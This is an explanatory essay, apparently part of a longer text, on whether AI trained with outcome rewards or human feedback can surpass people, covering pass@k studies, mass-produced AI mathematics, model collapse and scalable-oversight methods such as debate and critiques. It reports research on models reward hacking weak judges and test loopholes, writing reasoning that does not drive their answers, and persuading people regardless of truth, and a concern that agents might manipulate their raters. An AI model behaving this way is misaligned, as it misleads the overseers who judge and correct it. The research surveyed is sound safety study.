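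The Chinese company DeepSeek used this method to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which Guo, Yang and colleagues describe in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Nature, 2025). They started from a base model and skipped the usual fine-tuning on demonstrations because they suspected that human-written reasoning would restrict what the model explored. They rewarded the model for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right places. For reasoning tasks, they avoided a learned reward model because the model being trained tends to learn to exploit its mistakes when training is large-scale.

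During training, the model's accuracy on a single attempt at the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. Its solutions grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches without having been shown examples of either.

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, R1-Zero did not start from scratch, because its base model had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including worked solutions. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For the final model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added thousands of demonstrations of readable reasoning and later used reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

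Human guidance about how to reason can still help when a task has one standard procedure. Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, studied the task of deciding whether two figures in company documents refer to the same fact. Professional annotators had written out the reasoning for 10,000 examples. Results barely changed when only a tenth of these were used before reinforcement learning, or when a quarter of them were randomly corrupted. When a language model wrote the reasoning instead, following a four-step procedure that people had specified, the results matched those from a human-written set ten times as large.

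The random corruptions apparently cancelled out, as random labelling errors do, but an error in the four-step procedure would not cancel out, because every explanation follows that procedure. Different mathematics and programming problems need different approaches, so DeepSeek's worry about restricting exploration is more plausible for them.

Rewarding a model for its answer also doesn't constrain how it reaches that answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 40 reasoning tasks and tested whether its answers depended on the reasoning it wrote. They cut the reasoning off at successive points and measured how much the probability of the final answer changed. This dependence fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks. On 17, it became harder for a second model to work out the answer from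 the reasoning alone. In many of these cases, the model had in effect settled on its answer before it wrote any reasoning.

For tasks where both measures ended up low, training the model to answer directly worked about as well. Reasoning became more important on tasks where accuracy rose by over 50 points. Training on a small set of good worked examples before reinforcement learning also helped, as did an extra reward for reasoning that affects the answer. People checking a model's method can't assume that a correct answer came from the reasoning written before it.

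### The era of experience

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, generalized from results like these in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that high-quality human data is running out and that imitation can't take a system beyond what people already know. They think future systems should learn mostly from the consequences of their own actions, over long periods, with rewards from the environment.

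"Welcome to the Era of Experience" distinguishes outcomes from what it calls human prejudgement. An expert who rates a cake recipe after reading it is guessing at the result, whereas someone who eats the cake can report how it tastes. Both are human feedback, but a system trained on the expert's ratings can't discover a good recipe that the expert underrates.

More data doesn't cancel some kinds of error, and Silver and Sutton give a historical example. A system trained to reason like people 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical event by spirits, and one trained to reason like people 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. To go further, either system would have to make predictions, run experiments and revise its ideas. Silver and Sutton also cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and generated 100 million more using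 a program that checked them.

An outcome can be easy to measure and still be the wrong goal. The hospital software described earlier learned from a real outcome, the cost of care, and it underestimated how ill Black patients were. Silver and Sutton, who list signals such as profit, exam results and heart rate, answer that a system could adjust its reward when people show concern or dissatisfaction, so developers could gradually correct a badly chosen goal.

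Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects to this answer in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He argues that a sufficiently capable agent with rewards of this kind could gain by deceiving or manipulating the people whose reactions set its goals. Wentworth has a similar worry about systems that pursue high ratings. Taking the reward from the world removes raters' mistakes about which Go move or proof is good, but someone still has to decide what to reward when the goal is human welfare.

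Silver and Sutton's main claim, which is about capability, assumes that learning from outcomes gives a system new abilities. That is hard to doubt for AlphaGo Zero, which began with random play, but researchers disagree about whether it holds for a language model already trained on a large part of the web.

### New abilities or more reliable old ones?

The dispute is about results on a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. For example, a base model might have a 5% chance of solving each problem in a test on each attempt. Training might then raise this chance to 60% on half the problems and lower it to zero on the other half.

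| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 30% |
| 4 | 19% | 49% |
| 16 | 56% | 50% |
| 64 | 96% | 50% |

The trained model is six times as likely to be right on the first attempt, but the base model can solve more of the problems if it gets enough attempts.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared base models from the Qwen and Llama families with versions trained on verifiable rewards, on tests of mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k increased. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9% at k = 128.

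With enough attempts, a model may reach the right answer through bad reasoning. The researchers therefore read each model's solutions to the hardest questions it had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The base model had at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of 25 questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Luck is even less likely to explain success in programming, where a solution has to pass all the unit tests.

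Yue and colleagues also found that the base models gave reasonable probabilities to the trained models' solutions. They concluded that the trained models' reasoning abilities "originate from and are bounded by the base model". By contrast, training on a stronger model's solutions extended the range of problems a model could solve.

The exponential formula for RLHF shows why we might expect such a limit. If the reward is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β) on every problem. At β = 0.1, a 1% chance of success becomes 99.6%, but a chance of one in a billion becomes only about one in 45,000, and a chance of zero stays zero. The formula never lowers the odds, so it does not explain why a model would get worse at some problems. That loss must come from the way actual training departs from the optimum.

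Even if Yue and colleagues are right, their result doesn't show that AI systems can't surpass people. The base model's rare successes may include solutions that none of the people who supplied its training data would have found. Making those successes common would also be a large practical gain, because a user who asks a question once is unlikely to benefit from an answer that appears in one attempt out of a hundred, unless something can pick it out from the other 99.

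One reply is that the training Yue and colleagues studied was too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Nvidia researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles, with measures to keep its answers varied. They report that the trained model solved some problems that the base model failed no matter how many attempts it got, particularly in areas where the base model was weak.

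Another reply is that the training problems were badly chosen. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 attempts contains no success 98% of the time. Every advantage in such a group is zero, so the model learns nothing from it, even though these are the problems that would extend the model's range. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) sorted problems by how many attempts a model needed to solve them. In each of three rounds, the model received worked solutions to about 20 problems near or just beyond its limit, then trained with verifiable rewards on problems of suitable difficulty.

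Across five models and three mathematics tests, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5. Models trained this way solved 226 of the 538 cases in which a base model had failed all 256 attempts. Some of these successes may be luck, since a problem with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt goes unsolved in 256 attempts about 77% of the time and may then be solved in the next 256. The total number of unsolved cases fell by only 188, so the trained models also failed 38 cases that the base models had solved.

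This shows that the limit can move, but it doesn't show that outcomes alone can move it, because the worked solutions came from a teacher model. Yue and colleagues had already found that a stronger teacher could extend a model's range.

Yang's September 2026 re-analysis, *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, questions whether the crossovers were real. The estimates of pass@k for different values of k come from the same attempts, so separate error bars at each k can't establish that two curves cross. Yang therefore required evidence that the trained model was ahead at some smaller k and behind at some larger one, allowing for all values of k at once. Of nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, only one met this standard, and only narrowly. None met it after correcting for the number of comparisons.

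The other crossovers could still be real, because some of the tests were weak. In one, a real crossover of the estimated size would have had only about a 14% chance of meeting the standard. Yang also found that the limit on answer length can create or hide a crossover. Base models often write longer solutions, so a short limit cuts off more of their answers. For one model, there was no crossover at a limit of 8,000 tokens, an unproven one at 16,000 and a well-supported one at 32,000.

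For a cleaner test, Yang used the longest limit and 1,060 competition problems, after removing any that overlapped with one model's training data. The table shows the trained model's lead over its base model in percentage points.

| Trained model | Lead at one attempt | Lead at 128 attempts | Supported crossover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | yes |
| ProRL, 1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | yes |
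| AceReason-Nemotron, 7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | no |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | no |

The ProRL model, which its developers had presented as evidence that longer training extends a model's range, was one of the two that fell behind. But the losses were small, coming from the 2% to 3% of problems that the base model could solve and the trained model never did. Most hard problems became easier. Problems that a base model had solved only once in 128 or 256 attempts typically became two to seven times as likely to be solved, if they stayed solvable at all.

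On these problems, the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer, often the base model's most common answer. In most cases it failed even when Yang started it off with up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution. Training affected two AIME problems very differently, though the base model had solved each in 14 of 128 attempts. The ProRL model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other.

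This resembles the mushroom classifier, which always made a mistake that most, but not all, annotators made. Training made the model more consistent, which helped when its usual approach led to the right answer and hurt when it didn't. The checker couldn't correct the new mistakes because they occurred on test problems, not in training.

In Yang's own training runs, all four versions trained with verifiable rewards fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096, whereas a version fine-tuned on demonstrations stayed ahead. So outcome training does narrow some models, but not all, and the loss affects few problems. This evidence comes from small open models, so it doesn't establish a general limit, and we can infer little from it about much larger models trained for longer.

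### Mathematics in late 2026

Mathematics provides the most striking evidence about larger models. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, maintains the FrontierMath benchmark. Its hardest tier, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. According to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, a September 2026 article by the Chinese outlet QbitAI, the best score was about 5% when Tier 4 launched in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated.

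The people who wrote these problems already know the answers. To surpass every contributor, a system has to solve problems that nobody has solved. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI says each result took, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

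OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). About 42% of the results have a complete proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. People have to check the rest by reading them. OpenAI withdrew three papers a day after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated one and affected the other two, and OpenAI revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

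Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects that most of the results are correct or fixable but that some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he is concerned about the proofs that have no Lean version. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve.

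The company has made several larger claims, with different amounts of support.

| Claim | Computer check | Human check |
|---|---|---|
| A solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid motion (September) | Lean proof | A Cambridge-led team found that the Lean proof differs from the written one |
| The Exponential Time Hypothesis, about how fast algorithms can be, is false (26 October) | Lean proof of a slightly weaker result that still refutes it | Outside review unfinished in early November |
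| Yang-Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, exists mathematically (26 October) | None made public | OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of physicists examines it |

The Navier-Stokes and Yang-Mills entries come from Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Anders Hansen, who led the Cambridge study, thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, but not the one in the paper. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* describes the weaker result in the second Lean proof. Two of the researchers who proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis are helping to lead the review. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* quotes their warning against treating their participation as certification. *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits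 Expert Verdict* (2026) still described the result as unconfirmed on 7 November, by which time Anthropic had also claimed a disproof.

If even a modest share of these results holds up, a system has solved problems that no one who wrote its training data had been able to solve. Removing people's random errors can't explain that, because there was no correct solution among their answers to select by vote, but combining known ideas in new ways might.

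The results don't establish that learning from outcomes produced the gains, though, because OpenAI hasn't published how it trained these models. The gains could come from verifiable rewards, a better base model, expert demonstrations, longer thinking when answering, or some combination. Outsiders can't tell which part of training made a proof possible, even when they can check that the proof is correct.

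### The people who write the checks

Automatic checks still depend on human judgement, because people choose the problems, write the tests and decide what counts as correct. This causes little trouble in Go, where the rules determine exactly who has won. Elsewhere, the check usually only approximates what people want.

A Lean proof shows that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that the statement means what the mathematicians intended. For example, Lean defines subtraction on the natural numbers so that 2 − 3 equals 0, and a careless translation of a claim about differences could turn a hard problem into a trivial one. When Leech and colleagues wrote about OpenAI's manuscripts four days after their release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

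Tests with known answers can be wrong too. Expert mathematicians wrote the FrontierMath problems, but an update accompanied by Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) addressed errors in 42% of them.

Programming has the same difficulty. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks from real software projects, which human developers had already screened for unfair tests. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions, according to *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, an article on the technology site The Decoder. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set. The rate is probably lower among the tasks OpenAI didn't audit, because models failed those less often.

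SWE-bench Verified measures models, but developers use similar tests as rewards in training. Suppose a check passes wrong solutions at a rate of a and rejects correct ones at a rate of b. A correct solution then has an average reward of 1 − b and a wrong one an average of a, so the advantage of being correct is

1 − a − b

The gap between how often a check accepts correct solutions and how often it accepts incorrect ones has the same role as 1 − 2η in Angluin and Laird's analysis of noisy labels, where η is the probability that a label is wrong. If the check's errors are random and the gap is above zero, training still favours correct solutions but needs more attempts than it would with a perfect check.

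A faulty test's errors are rarely random, however. If the test requires a function name that the task never mentions, it rejects every correct program that uses another name, and more training won't average this out. A test with a loophole is worse, because the model can learn to exploit the loophole, as in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment.

Checks on outcomes are easier to correct than most human ratings. A developer who finds a bad unit test can fix it once and rerun it on every program, whereas a misconception that most raters share may affect every comparison they make. But someone has to notice the fault first, and a model's high score on the faulty test doesn't reveal it.

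### Training on unchecked output

AlphaGo Zero kept getting better by training on millions of games it played against itself. The result of each game depended on the rules of Go as well as on its own play. A language model that trains on its own writing can get worse, because unchecked text gives it no information about where it is wrong.

The decline can start even if each model learns its training data perfectly. Suppose 2% of the recipes on a website use saffron. A model learns this figure exactly and writes 100 new recipes, which are the only training data for the next model. There is a 13% chance that none of the 100 uses saffron, in which case no later model will use it either. If some do, the share has probably changed by chance to 1% or 3%, and the next model learns that figure instead. Over enough generations, the share drifts until either no recipe uses saffron or all of them do.

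Each model inherits the previous model's random errors, so they become systematic. These errors would average out if each model were trained on fresh human recipes.

Shumailov and colleagues called this *model collapse* in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Nature, 2024). They identify three sources of error. Sampling loses rare cases, the model can't represent the data perfectly, and training doesn't find the best parameters. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new version on the previous version's output. The ninth-generation model continued a passage about church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. The decline was much smaller when each generation's training data included 10% of the original text.

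Images can deteriorate in the same way. An article in Communications of the ACM describes work at Rice University in which image generators trained on their predecessors' output produced human faces with a crosshatch pattern. The article also raises the concern that the web data used to train future models already includes chatbot text.

The main reply is that these experiments discard most or all of the human data at each step, which real developers have no reason to do. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared replacing the old data with adding to it. In a simple regression model, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, while adding to it keeps the error within about 1.64 times its first-generation level. They found the same contrast in experiments with language models. Keeping the old data makes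 collapse less likely, but it doesn't make a model better than its original data.

Generated data can improve a model only if it is better than what the model would write on average, so there has to be some way to select it. Feng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Model Collapse* that even an imperfect verifier can be enough to prevent model collapse. Training on verifiable rewards is one form of this selection, in which the model learns from its own attempts and a check determines which ones to reinforce.

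Another option is to train on text from a stronger model. Microsoft's Phi-1, a small model for programming, trained partly on textbook passages that GPT-3.5 wrote. According to Communications of the ACM, Phi-1 outperformed models ten times its size, with one exception. Such passages could also contain GPT-3.5's mistakes, but unit tests can catch many errors in code. Essays and medical advice have no such test, so a person or another model has to select the good examples, and if the selector makes the same mistake as the writer, it will stay in the data.

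## Can people with help judge work they could not do themselves?

A person judging an essay or medical advice may know less about the subject than the system that wrote it. *Scalable oversight* is the study of how to help people supervise systems that outperform them.

### When is checking easier than producing?

Most of these methods assume that it is easier to recognise a good answer than to produce one. This is true of factorising numbers. Few people could find the factors of 8,633 in their heads, but anyone told that they are 89 and 97 can check this by multiplying them on paper in a minute. Even for numbers too long for anyone to factor, a laptop can check a proposed pair almost instantly, and a persuasive argument for a wrong pair would not change the result.

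A long policy argument is hard to check. Suppose a model writes a 60-page case for abolishing a city's bus fares, with 200 factual claims, and the conclusion depends on one that is false. A reader who checks 20 claims at random has a 10% chance of picking the false one. If she also fails to recognise a false claim three times in ten, her chance of catching it falls to 7%. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) accounts for both kinds of failure by making its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Even a perfect check of all 200 claims would not reveal a cost that the model left out.

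### Splitting a question into parts

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed *iterated amplification*, in which a person answers a hard question by dividing it into smaller ones. To decide about the bus fares, she might ask copies of a model how much money the fares bring in, how many drivers would switch to the bus, and what the extra buses would cost. She combines their answers into a verdict, and the model is then trained to give that verdict directly.

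At first the model's answers are random, so the person can answer only questions she could answer alone. The model learns those answers, which lets her answer slightly harder questions with its help, and the cycle repeats. If each question divides into five and the process goes six levels deep, the final answer depends on 5⁶, or 15,625, simple questions, although nobody handles more than five at a time. A second model learns to imitate how she divides questions and combines answers, so she doesn't have to take part every time.

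Training rewards the model for matching the combined answer, and nothing outside the process checks whether that answer is good. If the person never thinks to ask who would lose from a policy, the trained model will probably overlook those people too. If random slips make one simple answer in a thousand wrong, about 16 of the 15,625 will be wrong.

Christiano and colleagues tested the training on five artificial tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, with a program in place of the person. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to divide a question, while the other model needed tens of millions of correct answers. The researchers say the experiments provide no evidence on whether people can divide up real problems, which the method depends on.

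### Critiques written by a model

A model can also help by pointing out faults in an answer before a person judges it. Saunders and colleagues tried this in 2022 with summaries of texts. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the model's critiques helped people find flaws. Larger models were better critics, but their answers were harder to criticise.

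McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI used RLHF to train models to critique code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). The models caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code, and people preferred the models' critiques of naturally occurring errors to human ones 63% of the time. The models also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called "flawless".

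However, the critics sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones. Because the critics are trained on human ratings, a rater who can't tell a real bug from a plausible false one may reward both, and raters who prefer critiques that look thorough would encourage more false reports.

Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps a model judge code and logic puzzles. In three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. In the other two it made no difference. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.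 This pattern is plausible, but five pairings are too few to establish it.

### Debate between two models

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method in 2018. Two equally capable models argue for opposite answers, a judge reads the exchange, and training rewards the model the judge picks. They hoped lying would be a losing strategy because the opponent gains by exposing the lie. In the bus-fare example, the opponent could point out the false claim, so the judge would have to check one claim instead of 200.

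The judge still has to recognise which side is right about that claim. According to *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the original proposal acknowledged that people might not understand the debates. A judge who can't follow the dispute may choose the answer that seemed more likely before the debate, or the debater who sounds more confident.

### Non-experts compared with experts

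Researchers can test these methods on questions experts can answer, by measuring how close non-experts get to the experts with a model's help. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues found that people who could chat with an unreliable assistant did substantially better than either the assistant or the same people working alone.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, while the judges saw only the question, two possible answers and the debate. A tool checked whether each quotation came from the story. In the comparison method, called *consultancy*, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

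| Help for the judge | Human judges correct | Model judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

In earlier research, people who could read the stories scored 89% on a wider set of hard questions, and they would probably have scored higher on the questions used here. Debate therefore brought people who could not read the stories close to the accuracy of those who could. When Khan and colleagues selected for more persuasive arguments, model judges became more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancy, where selection helped the wrong side more.

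The results depend on the quotation tool. Khan and colleagues point out that without it, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right. Also, the judges lacked only information, whereas someone judging an advanced proof may have all the information and still not understand the proof.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with consultancy on nine tasks, using models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. It also beat having the judge answer alone when only the debaters could read an article that most of the judges needed. On tasks such as mathematics and logic, where debaters and judges had the same information, debate gave the weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone. When a consultant could choose its own answer, judges were equally convinced whether that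 answer was right or wrong, so training on their verdicts could reinforce the consultant's mistakes.

### Prior beliefs and rhetorical tricks

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people in a setting without hidden articles. The debates covered ten unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the judges began with a false belief about the subject. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy did not improve it. When groups of judges cast weighted votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

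These are real gains, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two statements. Results for model judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although the fall was not statistically significant.

Debate may help least where a judge's bias is strongest. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Accuracy improved by 15.2% for those who started with mainstream beliefs, but by only 4.7% for sceptics.

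A debater can also exploit how people read arguments. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about who was guilty in detective stories. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. On average, this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. The study was too small to show an effect for any single trick. Typical tricks may also work less well, because the researchers kept only manipulated debates that had changed at least one model's verdict. If both sides learned the tricks, some of the effect might cancel out, but the judge would still learn nothing from them.

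### Persuading without informing

A skilled model may persuade judges without making them better informed. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI systems with human persuaders in text conversations about British policy. The humans included 56 elite debaters, who had hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved people's opinions 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, relative to a conversation about something else, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further.

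The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplied. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters given extra coaching. The total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims. People's impressions of whether their partner had made things up were almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of claims that were false.

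Among people the researchers contacted again 5 to 10 months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring about lasting political influence but not about ratings, because raters give their verdict right after reading.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that arguing for the truth gave models less of a persuasive advantage than it gave humans. When listeners had little confidence in their own answer, models were equally persuasive whether they argued for a truth or a falsehood. People who ask for help with a judgement often lack that confidence.

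The persuader had no opponent in either study, so both studies are closer to consultancy than to debate. An opponent could expose false claims, but not all of them if one side makes 37 and the other has space to answer only three. Khan and colleagues therefore limited the length of arguments, in addition to verifying quotations. Their finding that persuasive debaters made judges more accurate may not hold if either restriction is removed.

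### Replacing raters with a model

Developers can also replace the human rater with a model. They write principles, such as "choose the less harmful reply", and the model compares replies according to them. Its choices then serve as the reward. This method is called *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF).

Using a model to compare replies removes fatigue, since it applies the same standard to the thousandth pair as to the first. It also removes differences between raters, much as Goldberg's formulas removed psychologists' changes of mind. Some inconsistency remains. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a small Qwen3 model changed its verdict 32% of the time when the order of the replies was swapped, and stronger MiniMax models did so 12% to 15% of the time. The stronger models also favoured padded replies less, but still showed some of that bias.

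Asking the same model repeatedly adds little, because it tends to repeat its errors. The study estimated the correlation between errors at 0.94 or more for Qwen3 models and about 0.7 for MiniMax models. By the standard formula for correlated raters, a hundred verdicts from one of these models provide only as much information as 1 to 1.5 independent verdicts. Mixing different models may not help much either. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three leading judges was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge 89.55%, because the top models made most of the same mistakes.

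Model raters can also keep human biases, because they learned from human text and people still choose the principles they apply. If a principle favours "respectful" replies, a model that has learned to associate African American English with rudeness may apply that prejudice more consistently than any human rater.

A system in training can exploit ratings from a model, just as it can exploit ratings from a person. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems and used a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. They used the known answers only to measure accuracy.

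| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model judging alone | 72.6% | accuracy fell while the reward rose |
| Weaker model judging after a critique | 74.7% | accuracy held up through many further steps |
| Known answers | 77.3% | |

The same model solved the problems and played the critic. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but left less room for a careful explanation. Even with debate, people still had to notice one of the judge's biases and design around it.

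Scalable oversight protocols such as debate remain mostly experimental. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production.

### Wider gaps in ability

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) models oversight as a contest in which the overseer and the system have Elo ratings, like chess players. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, four contests were tested, and debate had the highest success rate at a given gap in ratings, but success fell in all four as the system grew stronger.

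One response is for people to oversee a slightly stronger model, which then oversees a stronger one, and so on in a chain. In an invented example, a system is 800 points above the person, and checking is easier than deceiving by the equivalent of 400 points. The table assumes that the chain works only if every step succeeds, and that failures are independent.

| Steps in the chain | Gap per step | Each step succeeds | Whole chain succeeds |
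|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% |

Adding steps helps at first, but each one adds a chance of failure. Engels similarly derives a best number of steps, which depends on the contest and the gap. The assumption that steps fail independently may be optimistic, since models that learned the same misconception from human text could pass it along the whole chain.

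### Values and taste

A system can surpass people at producing things without surpassing them at judging those things. If readers prefer its poems to every poem people have written, it is a better poet by the readers' standard. It is less clear how it could judge poems better than those readers, since their opinions set the standard.

An AI system could surpass a person in a modest way by applying her standards more reliably than she does. A judge at a jam competition, for example, may mark down the fortieth jar because her palate is tired. A system that predicts the score she would have given it first thing in the morning avoids that error, but it keeps any prejudice she has against marmalade.

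A system could also know facts that a judgement depends on. Raters in Sap and colleagues' experiment found tweets less offensive after learning the author's likely dialect, perhaps without changing their values. But facts alone don't determine how much weight to give someone's feelings, and somebody has to decide which facts to mention.

A more ambitious answer is that the better verdict is the one people would endorse if they had more time and information and had heard the best arguments. The philosopher David Hume took a related view in "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), which sets the standard as the joint verdict of practised critics free from prejudice. In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed that an advanced AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. By this standard, a system surpasses its raters if it predicts their considered verdicts better than their first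 reactions do.

Christiano and colleagues point out that a model of what people would prefer without their cognitive limits is not identifiable, because nobody ever observes people's true preferences. A developer could run a partial test by giving raters the relevant facts and a week to think, then checking whether the system had predicted their new judgments. But this can't test predictions of what they would think after far more reflection than anyone has time for.

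The result may also depend on who guides the reflection. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, 48% of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI instructed to argue for it. They had considered arguments, but an AI arguing against the policy might have strengthened their opposition. Debate would let them hear both sides, but *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that a model judge's prior beliefs significantly influenced its judgments on subjective questions.

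People may also still disagree after reflecting carefully. A system could then predict what each person would endorse, but combining their verdicts would require a voting rule, as with the replies about the bicycle tyre, and someone would have to choose that rule.

It isn't obvious that a considered preference should always override a present one. Someone who loves pop songs might come to prefer string quartets after a hundred hours of listening. That wouldn't make his enjoyment of pop a mistake, and if a system played him quartets tonight for this reason, he would probably enjoy them less than pop.
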